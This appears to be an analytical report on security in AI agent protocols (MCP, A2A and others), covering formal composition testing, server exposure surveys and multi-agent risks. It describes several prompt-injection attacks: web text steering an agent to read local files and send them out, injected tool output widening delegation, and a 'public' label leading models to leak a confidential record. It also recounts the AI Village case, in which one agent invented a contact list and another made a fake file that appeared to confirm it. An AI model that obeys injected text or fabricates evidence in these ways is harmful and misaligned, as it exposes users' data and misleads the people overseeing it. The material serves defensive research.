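OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in MCP's design. The company, which sells security products, ran commands on six live platforms, lists registered vulnerabilities in ten products, and estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable. Internet scans cannot confirm that figure because they miss servers that run only on someone's own computer. OX Security asked Anthropic to have the SDKs start only approved commands or servers declared in advance, which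 would protect every product built on them.

According to OX Security, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour expected and said that developers were responsible for checking what reaches the settings. BD TechTalks reports that Microsoft and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, also called it expected. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* sets out the maintainers' reasoning, though it does not mention OX Security. Starting a local server means running its code, so a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The policy adds that the local transport "is not a sandbox" and that deployers who want isolation must enforce it.

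Clients have a duty as well. Cantina, another security company, cites MCP's rule that clients offering one-click installation of local servers must show the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. This is weak protection on its own because users readily approve prompts.

The maintainers are right that an SDK cannot tell whether an arbitrary program is harmful. Lists of approved commands also have limits. One of the ten products had such a list, and OX Security's researchers bypassed it. But OX Security has the better argument about defaults. When it published its findings, only three of the ten products had a patch. An SDK that accepted only declared servers by default would protect the users of products whose developers do nothing, and developers with unusual needs could turn the restriction off.

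The maintainers' later plans do not settle the dispute. A roadmap updated on 16 November 2026 proposes that local servers use the same HTTP-based messages as remote ones, but the client would still start the local server as a program (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The roadmap does make the protocol thicker elsewhere. Futurum Group's account of the April summit, *MCP Dev Summit 2026*, reported that the project had ruled out expanding into identity. By November, agent identity was one of the project's priorities, partly because sub-agents should get narrower authority than their parents. The maintainers describe these plans as current thinking rather than firm commitments, and are aiming for the next release on 30 March 2027.

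### How deployers configure public servers

Leaving protection to deployers works only if they act when they have both the duty and the means. Proof that they routinely don't would count heavily against this position. The best available evidence comes from surveys of public MCP servers. These include one by Censys, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), which tested servers for vulnerabilities.

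| Survey | Servers or services | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* | 7,973 | 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth |
| Censys | 12,520 in late April | 687 advertised control over the underlying system, such as running commands |
| Padilla | 414 in July | 91.8% lacked OAuth, and the tests found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting |

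Padilla's 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, and some of those may still require a key, so the share open to everyone may be lower. Censys read the servers' descriptions of their tools without running them, and it judged that one alarming server was probably a decoy. Its count rose above 21,000 by 6 May, but it had only started collecting data on 24 April, so wider scanning may explain much of the rise. Padilla found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days and took this as a sign of deployment without security review, but many of them may have been short experiments.

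*A First Measurement Study* examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data. That fits the view that deployers adjust protection to the stakes. One serious exception was a server that a company had meant for internal use, where anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 customer records, including phone numbers and addresses.

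The results for deployers who did add protection are more worrying. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over an account. In 96.6% of the servers, the flaws involved dynamic registration. The sample was not random, because the tests required servers that supported dynamic registration. But all of these deployers made mistakes even though they had a specification to follow, which also weakens the case for relying on written protocol rules and supports ready-made protection such as Smithery's authorization server.

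Deployers also sometimes lack the information they need to act. Kraishan found that when a server in the MCP registry moves to a different host, the protocol does not notify clients that have already installed it. Deployers cannot review a change they do not know about, which is a good reason to add a notice to the protocol.

None of these surveys measured how often owners leave a server unprotected after learning that it exposes money or personal data. A follow-up to Padilla's disclosures could provide a first test by counting how many owners fixed the vulnerabilities once they knew about them. Of the 68 vulnerabilities, 19 were public when the paper appeared and 49 were still under a 90-day embargo.

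## Does protection hold when protocols are joined?

The orchestrator in the invoice system uses MCP to reach the payment server and A2A to reach the firm that checks suppliers. The orchestrator and the framework that runs it form the bridge that has to carry content and permissions between the two protocols. In other systems, the bridge can be a separate program.

Most of the protections described so far apply to one protocol, server or agent at a time. Critics say a system can be unsafe even if every part is sound, so a company can't assume it is safe to connect a well-tested payment server to an A2A partner with a signed agent card. A June 2026 draft that one contributor submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, describes "protocol pivoting", in which an attacker moves from one agent protocol into another.

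### Two working servers and an unsafe combination

Suppose an agent uses two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files to text, including files on the user's computer. The user asks the agent to summarize a web page that contains an injected instruction. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Snyk Labs study in which such a page led an agent to read a local file through the second server and send the contents out through the first.

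No message in this case was malformed. Fetching a page, reading a file and sending a request are all normal uses of the two servers. The danger comes from combining outside text, private files and a way to send data out. Call this set D, and let R₁ and R₂ be what each server provides:

- D = {outside text, private files, a way out}
- R₁ = {outside text, a way out}
- R₂ = {private files}

Neither R₁ nor R₂ contains all of D, but R₁ ∪ R₂ does. The missing rule is that text from the web must not authorise reading a local file and sending it out. Testing the servers one at a time will not reveal the problem, because together they can break this rule while each obeys all its own.

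The host also let one agent use both servers in the same task, treated the request for a summary as permission to read files, and recorded a series of ordinary actions without linking them.

The failure can fairly be attributed to one part, the host, which let a web page steer the second server. But the host needs a rule to follow, and neither server's developer is in a position to write it. Checking each part separately is also not enough because, as described earlier, Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that untrusted data can influence a plan in a team of agents even if every agent is secure by itself.

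### How AgentThread turns a specification into a test

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues built AgentThread to search for such failures systematically. It closely follows AgentRFC, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, and uses much the same eleven properties. The two papers' counts therefore overlap and don't confirm each other.

A person collects a protocol's specification, data formats, SDK documentation and example code. If these sources disagree, the specification's text takes precedence. Software then helps extract each rule into a record of who must do what, how binding the wording is and where it appears. The software rejects any record whose source passage is not in the document, and a compiler translates the records that pass into TLA+.

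TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A state gives every variable a value. A simplified model of the two-server case needs variables for whether outside text has entered the agent's context, whether the agent has read a file and whether the user approved that. One of the steps could be:

ReadFile: file server connected ∧ file_read′ = true

The prime mark means "after the step". Approval is not among the conditions, because MCP recommends asking the user but does not require it. The invariant to test is:

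(outside_text ∧ file_read) ⇒ approved

The model checker TLC then searches for a state that breaks the invariant. Here it finds one after two steps, fetching the page and reading the file, and returns those steps as a counterexample. TLC stops at the first violation, so the researchers ran it separately for each invariant, with a limit of 12 operations. If a sentence in the specification has two possible meanings, the model includes both.

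A counterexample shows only that the specification allows a bad state. To find out whether real software does too, the researchers wrote adapters that turn each step into an SDK call, and they checked the invariant after every call. When there was nothing to call, for example because an SDK had no function for recording consent, they inspected the source code instead. They ran 80 implementation tests in total.

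### Broken rules and missing rules

AgentThread applies eleven checks to each of five protocols: MCP, A2A, ANP, ACP and the Agent Client Protocol, which gives other software access to coding agents. (ANP here means the Agent Network Protocol, unlike in AgentRFC.) Of the 55 combinations of check and protocol, 35 have a finding.

| Protocol | Findings confirmed by tests | Findings in the specification only | Passed | Did not apply |
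|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A2A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| ANP | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| ACP | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 23 | 10 | 10 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many findings the tests confirmed. Its summary of the implementation tests lists two more for ANP and six for the Agent Client Protocol, which would bring the total to about 20. TLC found only 24 violated invariants in the single-protocol models, so about a third of the 35 findings seem to be omissions in a specification, without a sequence of steps that leads to a bad state.

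Few of the findings involve a broken rule. The clearest case is again MCP's rule that tool outputs MUST be sanitized. Zheng and colleagues sent five injected texts through the reference SDK, and all five came out unchanged. The rule arguably applies to servers rather than the SDK, but the researchers also tried 11 injection patterns on three official reference servers, for web pages, databases and Git repositories, and all 11 got through. These tests did not measure whether a model would act on the injected text.

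Most of the other findings concern weak or missing rules. A2A, for example, has no limit on delegation. The Agent Client Protocol does not restrict where an agent can write files, and it makes asking for permission optional. ANP has the strongest built-in identity and encryption of the five but does not fully cover consent, audit, revocation or protection against replayed messages.

### Eight pairs of protocols

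AgentThread models two joined protocols by keeping each protocol's steps and adding steps for the bridge, such as "MCP tool output becomes the input of an A2A task". Each model also lists the bridge's permissions, including which context it may write to and which tools it may use.

The researchers then checked 43 security obligations across eight such models. Of these, 31 require that the connection not open a path for an attack, such as from untrusted content to authority. The other 12 require the bridge to do only what it is allowed to do, for example by not creating its own logins. TLC found counterexamples to 30 of the 43. Another 40 checks tested only whether the models were well formed, and all passed.

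| Joined protocols | Obligations | Counterexamples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | The bridge gives an agent more authority than its original grant |
| MCP and MCP, in a chain | 7 | 5 | Injected text and trust pass from one server to the next |
| MCP and ACP | 4 | 3 | An action bypasses consent |
| A2A and ACP | 5 | 3 | The two protocols treat authority differently |
| A2A and A2A, across federated systems | 4 | 2 | Authority grows as agents delegate it |
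| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Injected text leads to an action on the user's computer |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified sender delivers unsafe content |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified agent passes on too much authority |

In the MCP and A2A case, an MCP tool returns text with an injected instruction. The bridge reads the text, which changes how it delegates over A2A, and another agent gets more authority than it was originally granted. In the invoice system, the firm that checks suppliers might be allowed to see only one supplier's name, and the injected text might lead the orchestrator to give the firm access to every invoice. Neither protocol's records would fully show how this happened, because the bridge is outside the scope of both.

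This case is limited evidence on whether protection holds when protocols are joined, because both protocols already had a relevant gap. MCP let the injected text through, and A2A did not limit delegation. The case shows that two known weaknesses can combine into something worse, but not that two sound protocols can become unsafe when joined. The pairs with ANP come closer to showing this, because ANP's identity check works correctly in them. However, the check cannot establish that a message's content is safe, and encryption can hide injected text from anyone who might have inspected it in transit.

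The bridges also limit what the 30 counterexamples can show. Neither protocol's specification defines a bridge, so the researchers had to write their own. Nine of the 80 implementation tests involve joined protocols, covering only two of the eight pairs, and four of those nine inspect code without running it. The MCP and A2A counterexample exists only in the model. The results therefore show that the specifications allow unsafe bridges, but not that the bridges companies use are unsafe. For instance, a framework that enforced attenuation could block the extra authority.

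As with AgentRFC, the models' small size mainly weakens the evidence from passes, because the 13 obligations that held could still fail in a larger system. The researchers also assumed that injected text can steer the agent and did not model how a language model responds to it. They acknowledge that 30 failures out of 43 is not a failure rate for deployed systems, because they chose the obligations themselves.

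### What live models sent across

*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which live models acted as the bridge between the two protocols. A local MCP tool gave the model a customer record, and the model could then either send a message to a remote A2A agent or stop. Standing instructions forbade sending confidential or sensitive content without authorisation. The record began with a line marking it confidential, began with a line marking it public and OK to share, or had neither line. The rest of the record was the same in all relevant respects.

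Each model had 40 trials per version, for 480 in total. The table shows how often the message contained at least one of six values copied exactly from the record, such as a name or an account number.

| Model | Marked confidential | No label | Marked public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |

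Whether the same data crossed the bridge depended on the model and on a one-line label that anyone who can edit the record can change. This is worrying, even though sending a record marked public is not necessarily a mistake. For Claude Sonnet 5, the label mainly affected whether it sent a message at all. GPT-5.6 Luna sent one in nearly every trial but usually left the values out.

The experiment cannot show whether marking a record confidential helps, because the models rarely leaked unmarked records either. It used ten invented scenarios and one set of instructions, and it would have missed leaks that paraphrased a record.

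Mahapatra also tested the opposite direction, in which the remote agent sent a message stating that someone had already approved an action. In 319 usable trials, no model requested a tool that would change anything. Mahapatra does not count this as resistance because the models made no such requests in the comparison trials either, so the test may have given them too little reason to make one.

### The only security control with an owner and enforcement

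AgentThread also records who is responsible for each control and whether the SDK enforces it. The researchers compiled 35 such records for MCP, A2A, ANP and the Agent Client Protocol, leaving out ACP because its project is archived. They found 32 gaps. In 18 of them, the specification assigns a duty, but the SDK has no mechanism to carry it out. A developer who uses such an SDK as supplied may reasonably assume that the library handles it.

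ANP's check of an agent's decentralised identifier was the only security control that both had an owner and was enforced. The other controls that SDKs enforced concerned message format or session handling. This weakens the earlier argument for protocol rules, that developers will ship a rule without thinking about it, because they do so only if someone builds the rule into the SDK.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that no protocol is responsible for the security of the bridge. This is slightly too strong for two Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers attached to the same host, because MCP's architecture document states that the host controls interactions between servers and enforces security boundaries. But the document doesn't specify which interactions the host should refuse, so a tester has no rule to test. In a chain, where one MCP server calls another, the first host may have no information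 about the second server. When the orchestrator passes an MCP result to an A2A agent, neither protocol assigns responsibility for checking it.

This also makes failures hard to report. Someone who finds a flaw in a payment server can tell its developer. But if the flaw appears only when a web server, a file server and a host are used together, each developer can correctly reply that their own part works as designed.

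### What newer versions change

AgentThread examined the November 2025 version of MCP and version 1.26.0 of its SDK. The July 2026 revision of MCP affects some of the findings.

| Finding about MCP | July 2026 revision | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials remain valid after a session closes | Removes sessions and ties a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them | Not in this form, but a token can still outlast the task |
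| Servers pass on unsanitized tool outputs | Keeps the MUST | Yes for the rule, but newer SDKs need a new test |
| User consent is only a recommendation | Keeps it as a SHOULD | Yes |
| Audit records are incomplete | Standardises tracing fields, but logging by clients remains a SHOULD | Mostly |
| Nothing proves which provider a tool belongs to | Warns clients not to rely on server names to tell tools apart | Yes |
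| No specific rule governs the bridge | Leaves interactions between servers to the host | Yes |

Removing sessions makes the biggest difference, because AgentThread's counterexample on credentials depended on a session closing. But servers that use handles instead need their own checks, for which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives only non-binding guidance. Servers must still sanitize outputs, but a server may belong to the attacker, and clients only "should" validate results before passing them to the model.

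A2A has also changed since version 0.3.25 of its SDK, which the researchers tested, and the protocol is now at version 1.0. That version requires an authorization check on every operation, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes how an agent can now pause a task to ask for a credential or a person's approval. If the request comes from further down a chain of agents, each agent can pass it up to the one that gave it the work. Pausing does not itself authorize anything, and agents must not assume that a credential they receive this way covers later messages.

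These changes weaken the finding on consent, since A2A now defines a way to ask for it. The delegation gap remains. In a July draft for the IETF, Sarker (2026) notes that neither MCP nor A2A defines a delegation chain that the receiving agent can verify cryptographically.

The audit gap may be the easiest to narrow. Ghumare notes that developers must still instrument each layer separately when a request crosses from A2A into MCP. But the bridge could record MCP's trace identifier and A2A's task identifier together, which would let the company connect an invoice it fetched through MCP to the task that followed. This trace would show the sequence of events, but not which text led the model to act.

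### Who should own the bridge

People who favour building protection into the protocol want specifications to define what a bridge must preserve. Zheng and colleagues call for explicit "composition contracts" and for someone to be responsible for enforcing them. For the invoice system, such a contract could require the orchestrator to keep invoice text separate from its instructions, never widen a grant and carry the trace identifier across, and both sides could then test whether these requirements are met.

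A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), but sharing a foundation does not by itself make anyone responsible for writing the contract. The "composition review" in MCP's November roadmap concerns how MCP's own features fit together, not how MCP works with A2A. Sarker proposes that the IETF fill the gaps that neither protocol covers, partly by reusing its existing standards.

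Supporters of framework limits would give the job to the host, as MCP's architecture document does. The framework can detect that text came from a web page and that the next tool call would read a private file. It can give the two servers to separate sub-agents, or use the labels described earlier to keep the web text out of the plan. But AgentThread's results show that developers can expect little of this from the SDKs, and the company's framework cannot control what the outside firm's agent does after receiving a task.

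Those who prefer the network interface would send both MCP and A2A traffic through one gateway. Lin's *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (2026) lists checks that A2A leaves to operators, including which agent cards to trust and which remote agents a company's own agents can reach. Lin writes for API7, a gateway vendor.

A gateway can record that the orchestrator fetched an invoice and then sent a task to the outside firm, but it cannot tell whether the invoice influenced the task. Blocking every A2A message that followed outside text would block the supplier check after every invoice, while allowing them all would let the attack through.

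One proposal would let all these places use the same checks. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter*, from April 2026, plans standard components that act at defined points, some to approve or reject content and others to alter it. They could run inside the application, beside it or on a remote server, and the plan also covers operations outside MCP. A talk at MCP Dev Summit North America (2026) described current practice as a patchwork of custom proxies. The charter lists the proposal as a draft, and the November roadmap does not make interceptors a priority, so approval may take longer.

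The framework seems best suited to own bridges inside one company, because it is the only one of the three that can normally connect incoming text to the action that follows. It still needs the protocols to carry grants and labels in a form the other side can interpret. Between companies, the receiving side has to do its own checks because it doesn't control the sender's framework.

Tests could show whether protection holds across a bridge, whoever is responsible for maintaining it. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers plan to use a test suite as a basis for generating and checking SDKs. AgentThread's test setup already runs two protocols and a bridge together. A developer could replace the researchers' bridge with a real one and check, for example, whether any task it sends over A2A carries more authority than the receiving agent's grant allows.

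## Can separate checks prevent harm from agents acting together?

A bridge could pass that test on every task it sends, and the system could still cause damage that no single task explains, because the test compares one task with one grant. One view is that checking agents separately is the right approach, because every harmful action is something a particular agent does, so no harm should remain if an enforcement point applies a sound limit to each agent. The opposing view is that some harms arise only when permitted actions combine. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, takes this second view and argues that safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system.

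Much of this is still a prediction. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents across different parts of the business, although coding products already ran teams of sub-agents.

### Two budgets and one account

Suppose the company has a second orchestrator, which buys equipment for the purchasing department. Neither orchestrator started the other, and they have no common parent. Each may spend €20,000 a day from the same account, but the company never wants more than €30,000 to leave that account in a day. On Tuesday the finance orchestrator pays out €18,000 and the purchasing orchestrator €16,000. Every local check passes, but the total of €34,000 exceeds the company's limit by €4,000.

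Separate checks are enough only if every combination of permitted actions is acceptable. If x and y are the two amounts spent, the two checks x ≤ €20,000 and y ≤ €20,000 guarantee only that

x + y ≤ €40,000

The simplest fix is to keep the checks separate and lower each limit to €15,000. The total then cannot exceed €30,000, and the orchestrators don't have to communicate. Separate limits can work for this harm because a total can always be divided into shares.

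Shares also block payments the account could cover. If finance has €18,000 of invoices and purchasing spends only €2,000, the last €3,000 of invoices has to wait. Measured in thousands of euros, the safe combinations of spending under the original limits cover an area of 20² − 10²/2 = 350. Equal shares allow 15² = 225, which rules out about 36% of them. Each share also shrinks as orchestrators are added, so with ten orchestrators, each gets €3,000 and none can pay a €5,000 invoice.

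The alternative is a shared ledger that records the total T spent by both. It approves a payment p only if

T + p ≤ €30,000

and then adds p to T. The ledger has to check and update the total in one indivisible step, as *ActWithin* does when it debits money. Otherwise, if T is €24,000 and both orchestrators request €5,000 at the same moment, both requests pass and the total reaches €34,000.

Every payment now has to wait for the ledger, which, like a gateway, becomes a single point of failure. The ledger also reveals information. If finance has spent €10,000 and the ledger rejects another €5,000, finance can work out that purchasing has spent more than €15,000. That hardly matters inside one company, but it could if two firms shared the account for a joint project. Reid and colleagues warn that such inferences accumulate, because an agent's refusals and concessions can reveal private facts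 even when its messages do not.

A compromise is to give each orchestrator €10,000 and lend the remaining €10,000 in blocks of €2,500. This resembles L3M's lending under one parent, except that the ledger takes the parent's place. The table compares the options for a day when finance has 36 payments of €500.

| Arrangement | Can the account lose more than €30,000? | Finance's requests to the ledger | What finance can learn about purchasing |
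|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 each | Yes | 0 | Nothing |
| €15,000 each | No | 0, but six payments have to wait | Nothing |
| Shared ledger | No | 36 | Its approximate spending, from refusals |
| Lending in blocks | No | 4, if the reserve is available | Whether it has borrowed much of the reserve |

Cryptography could further reduce the loss of privacy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind, suggests monitoring delegated work with secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs. The same technique could check a payment against the total without showing either firm the other's figures. The answer would still reveal some information, and the computation would add delay.

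### Harms that nobody can divide into shares

Spending is an easy case because amounts add up, but prices are harder. Suppose several sellers in an online marketplace use pricing agents, and each agent learns that competitors match its price cuts and follow its increases. Prices can settle above the competitive level even if the agents never message each other. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models behaved this way, and a study of German petrol stations that found margins rose after competitors adopted an older kind of pricing algorithm.

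That market is the best argument against relying on separate limits alone, because its sellers can cause harm together without any single price breaking a rule. A cap on each seller's price would help only if somebody knew the competitive price, so the marketplace has to look for patterns across sellers. It also has to require the sellers to cooperate, because they profit from the harm.

Tomašev and colleagues raise a similar problem with divided tasks. Someone can split a harmful project into parts that each look innocent, so its purpose appears only when the results are combined. On a small scale, someone could divide a €14,400 order into three payments of €4,800, each below the company's limit of €5,000 per invoice. A program that adds up payments per supplier can catch this. If the parts go to agents at different companies, perhaps nobody has enough information to notice.

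How well per-agent limits work also depends on how many agents one person can have. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which had more than 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 identifiable human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. A spending limit would therefore have to apply to the owner, which requires an identity system that links each agent to its owner.

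### Errors and injected text that spread

Suppose the reading sub-agent misreads €480 as €4,800. The orchestrator copies the amount into a task, and the paying sub-agent pays it. The amount is below the limit, and the last two agents have done what they were asked. Reid and colleagues recommend checking the final result against the original task, as well as each agent's part. Here, that means comparing the payment with the purchase order.

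Adding agents later in the chain may not do much to prevent failures. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's experiment with a chain of three agents that planned a task, carried it out and criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Reid and colleagues place more weight on structured hand-overs, in which agents fill in a fixed set of fields instead of writing free text. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a fixed set of fields, the booking agent would have found the airport field empty and asked. But a fixed format cannot detect a wrong value that is plausible, such as €4,800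 in an amount field.

Injected text adds the risk that agents copy it to one another. This undermines any safety calculation that treats their failures as independent. Suppose each orchestrator has a 1% chance of following a false instruction on a given day. If the failures were independent, both would fail on the same day with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one day in 10,000. If the same text always reaches both and affects them alike, they fail together one day in 100. Reid and colleagues propose limiting agents to monitored channels and attaching a record of origin to data at every hand-over. The second measure is close to the labels in multi-CaMeL, and it has the same dependence on every agent preserving them.

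### Agents that rely on one another's approval

The company could require a second agent to approve each payment. This is separation of privilege, the two-key rule from 1975, but the second approval adds little protection if both agents make the same mistake.

Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and others, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The significance of that figure depends partly on how many wrong answers were available, but agreement between models is clearly weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

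Discussion can make matters worse, since models tend to defer to an apparent consensus. In debate experiments that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive adversarial agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Comparing these results with Barrak's doesn't show whether agents are safer debating in a group or working in a chain, as Barrak's did, because the tasks also differed.

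Reid and colleagues suggest using different models and hiding the other agents' answers from each agent until it has given its own. For payments, the approving agent should also fetch the supplier's record and the purchase order directly instead of relying on the paying agent's summary.

### Conflicting changes to shared memory

Agents that share memory can undo one another's work without exceeding their permissions. Suppose two agents each copy a supplier's record. The first marks the supplier as no longer approved and saves the record. The second then corrects a phone number in its old copy and saves the whole record, which restores the approval.

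The standard remedy in databases is to give every record a version number and accept a change only if the version is still the one the agent read. The second agent would have to fetch the new record and make its correction there. This version check prevents accidental overwriting, but it cannot establish whether a new entry is true.

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, according to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

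No attacker took part, and creating an empty file is nearly harmless in itself. Using models from different companies wasn't enough to prevent the failure. A record of who created the file, and from what source, would at least have let the other agents distinguish it from a real contact list.

### Loops that consume resources

A limit on each agent can permit an enormous total. Suppose every agent may start only three sub-agents, and delegation can go five levels deep. The root agent could then have

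3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363

agents below it. The framework needs a cap on the whole tree, as well as on each agent.

Tomašev and colleagues describe another problem, in which barely qualified agents keep passing a task to one another when they run into difficulty. If each hand-over starts a new task with a new budget, limits on single tasks won't end the loop. They propose making agents wait before they can bid for the task again and charging a higher fee for each new delegation. A simpler addition would be a counter that travels with the task and stops it after, say, ten hand-overs. If the task moves between organisations, the counter would need a signature or a shared record, because otherwise one side could reset it.

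Sometimes agents never exchange tasks but share a resource. Reid and colleagues describe a team with a fixed daily allowance of paid requests to an outside service. Each agent uses the service whenever it helps with its own work, and the allowance runs out early. Even the agents that used little then have to stop.

Voluntary restraint works poorly when the agents belong to competitors, because a firm that limits its own use leaves more for the others to take. Reid and colleagues therefore want whoever runs the shared resource to enforce quotas or charge for use. A pause when total use passes a threshold would be a second safeguard.

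### Fresh authorisation along a chain

An agent can also exceed a limit because the limit changed while it was working. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which takes several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the beginning, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller may already be acting on the agreement, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

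Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a hand-over, a delay or a retry. For the shared account, a single request could check both the current grant and the current total, causing one delay instead of two. They also suggest a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final, which gives people time to intervene but loses some of the speed that made agents attractive.

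Tomašev and colleagues apply the same idea to longer chains. Each hand-over narrows the permissions, as attenuation requires, and in high-stakes work an agent receives them only when a task needs them and only for that task. The right to grant permissions is separate from the right to use them, so an agent may be allowed to pay suppliers but not to authorise another agent to do so. If monitoring detects suspicious behaviour, the system cancels the active tokens all along the chain. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker already cancels tokens along the chain when a company revokes a parent token, but only those it controls.

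Checking the work is harder. Suppose the company hires a firm to check suppliers, and that firm passes some of the work to a subcontractor. The company has no contract with the subcontractor and may have no access to its records. In the scheme Tomašev and colleagues propose, the firm checks the subcontractor's work and sends the company a signed report on it along with its own results. The company checks the firm's work and the signed report. If the subcontractor's mistake causes a loss, the company claims from the firm, which claims from the subcontractor.

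This is better at establishing who has to pay than whether the work is right. If the firm's agent approves a bad result from the subcontractor without examining it, the company still receives a valid signature. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having a third party certify the firm's monitoring, which shifts some of the company's trust from the firm to the certifier.

They also propose "liability firebreaks" at fixed points in long chains. An agent that reaches one must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person in charge for new authority. The agent's owner would presumably have to accept the responsibility because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an AI system cannot be held answerable for its actions. Stopping to ask is more useful for safety because it puts a person back in the chain before anything further happens.

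### Stopping agents across organisations

When an orchestrator stops, its sub-agents may keep running without anyone noticing. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass from each orchestrator to all its sub-agents, as it already does in L3M. They also recommend a maximum lifetime for every agent, in case the shutdown signal fails, and caps on the number of agents and their resource use.

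A lifetime limit works even when no message gets through. Suppose a paying sub-agent must renew its permission every ten minutes and can spend at most €500 a minute. If it misses the stop signal, the most it can still spend is

10 × €500 = €5,000

A one-minute limit would reduce this to €500, but then even a brief network failure would interrupt legitimate payments.

Both methods require control over the agents or their permissions. Reid and colleagues therefore distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under an agreement, and open environments with no common authority. The table applies this distinction to shared limits and stopping.

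| Who governs the agents | Who can enforce a shared limit | Who can stop the agents |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | That organisation | That organisation |
| Several organisations under an agreement | Whoever runs the shared platform or account | Each organisation stops its own, and the platform can pause their interactions |
| No common authority | Whoever controls a particular resource, for that resource only | Each owner stops its own, and nobody can stop them all |

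The company in the invoice example can stop its own orchestrators and refuse further requests from the supplier-checking firm, but it cannot stop agents that the firm or its subcontractor has started. Those agents may still hold copies of the company's data. A contract could require the firm to stop them and confirm that it has.

Reid and colleagues list halting a failure across many platforms as an open problem. Stock exchanges already pause trading after extreme price movements, and computer security teams coordinate their responses to incidents, but the operators of agent marketplaces, registries and identity services have no agreed way to halt together. An operator that triggered a wide halt might also have no legal protection against claims from businesses it interrupted. A shared halt signal would need strong authentication, because anyone who could forge it could shut down other people's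 agents.

Withdrawing credentials is similarly difficult. Without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might accept a credential that it is no longer valid. Short-lived credentials limit the damage, but Reid and colleagues note that these credentials are awkward for long-running agents.

### What existing security frameworks cover

A company might look for coverage of these failures in a published security framework, which here means a set of guidance, not the software that runs agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 such frameworks against 193 threats in nine categories. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific remedy.

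The highest-ranked framework came from the Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks. The framework gave at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats but scored 3 on only 14.5%. The lowest-ranked framework covered 6.2%. The table shows results for four categories relevant to agents acting together. ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE, and CDAO is the US Defense Department's digital and AI office.

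| Category | Average over 16 frameworks | Best framework | Its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable behaviour | 1.231 | CDAO's toolkit | 1.68 |
| Misplaced trust between agents | 1.369 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.09 |
| Workflow design | 1.543 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.06 |
| Corrupted memory | 1.578 | OWASP | 2.12 |

Misplaced trust between agents had the third-weakest coverage of the nine categories. No category's average reached 1.6, the level at which Nguyen and colleagues consider most frameworks to offer meaningful coverage. But the best framework differs by category, so a company that combines two or three frameworks will do better than these averages suggest.

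The scores are a rough guide. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to produce the list of threats, and one expert carried out the initial review. Every threat counts equally, however likely or serious it is. Five threats are not covered by any framework, but one is a catch-all for other risks of trust between agents, which no framework could be expected to address by name. The scores also measure only whether guidance exists, and following it may not prevent the failure.

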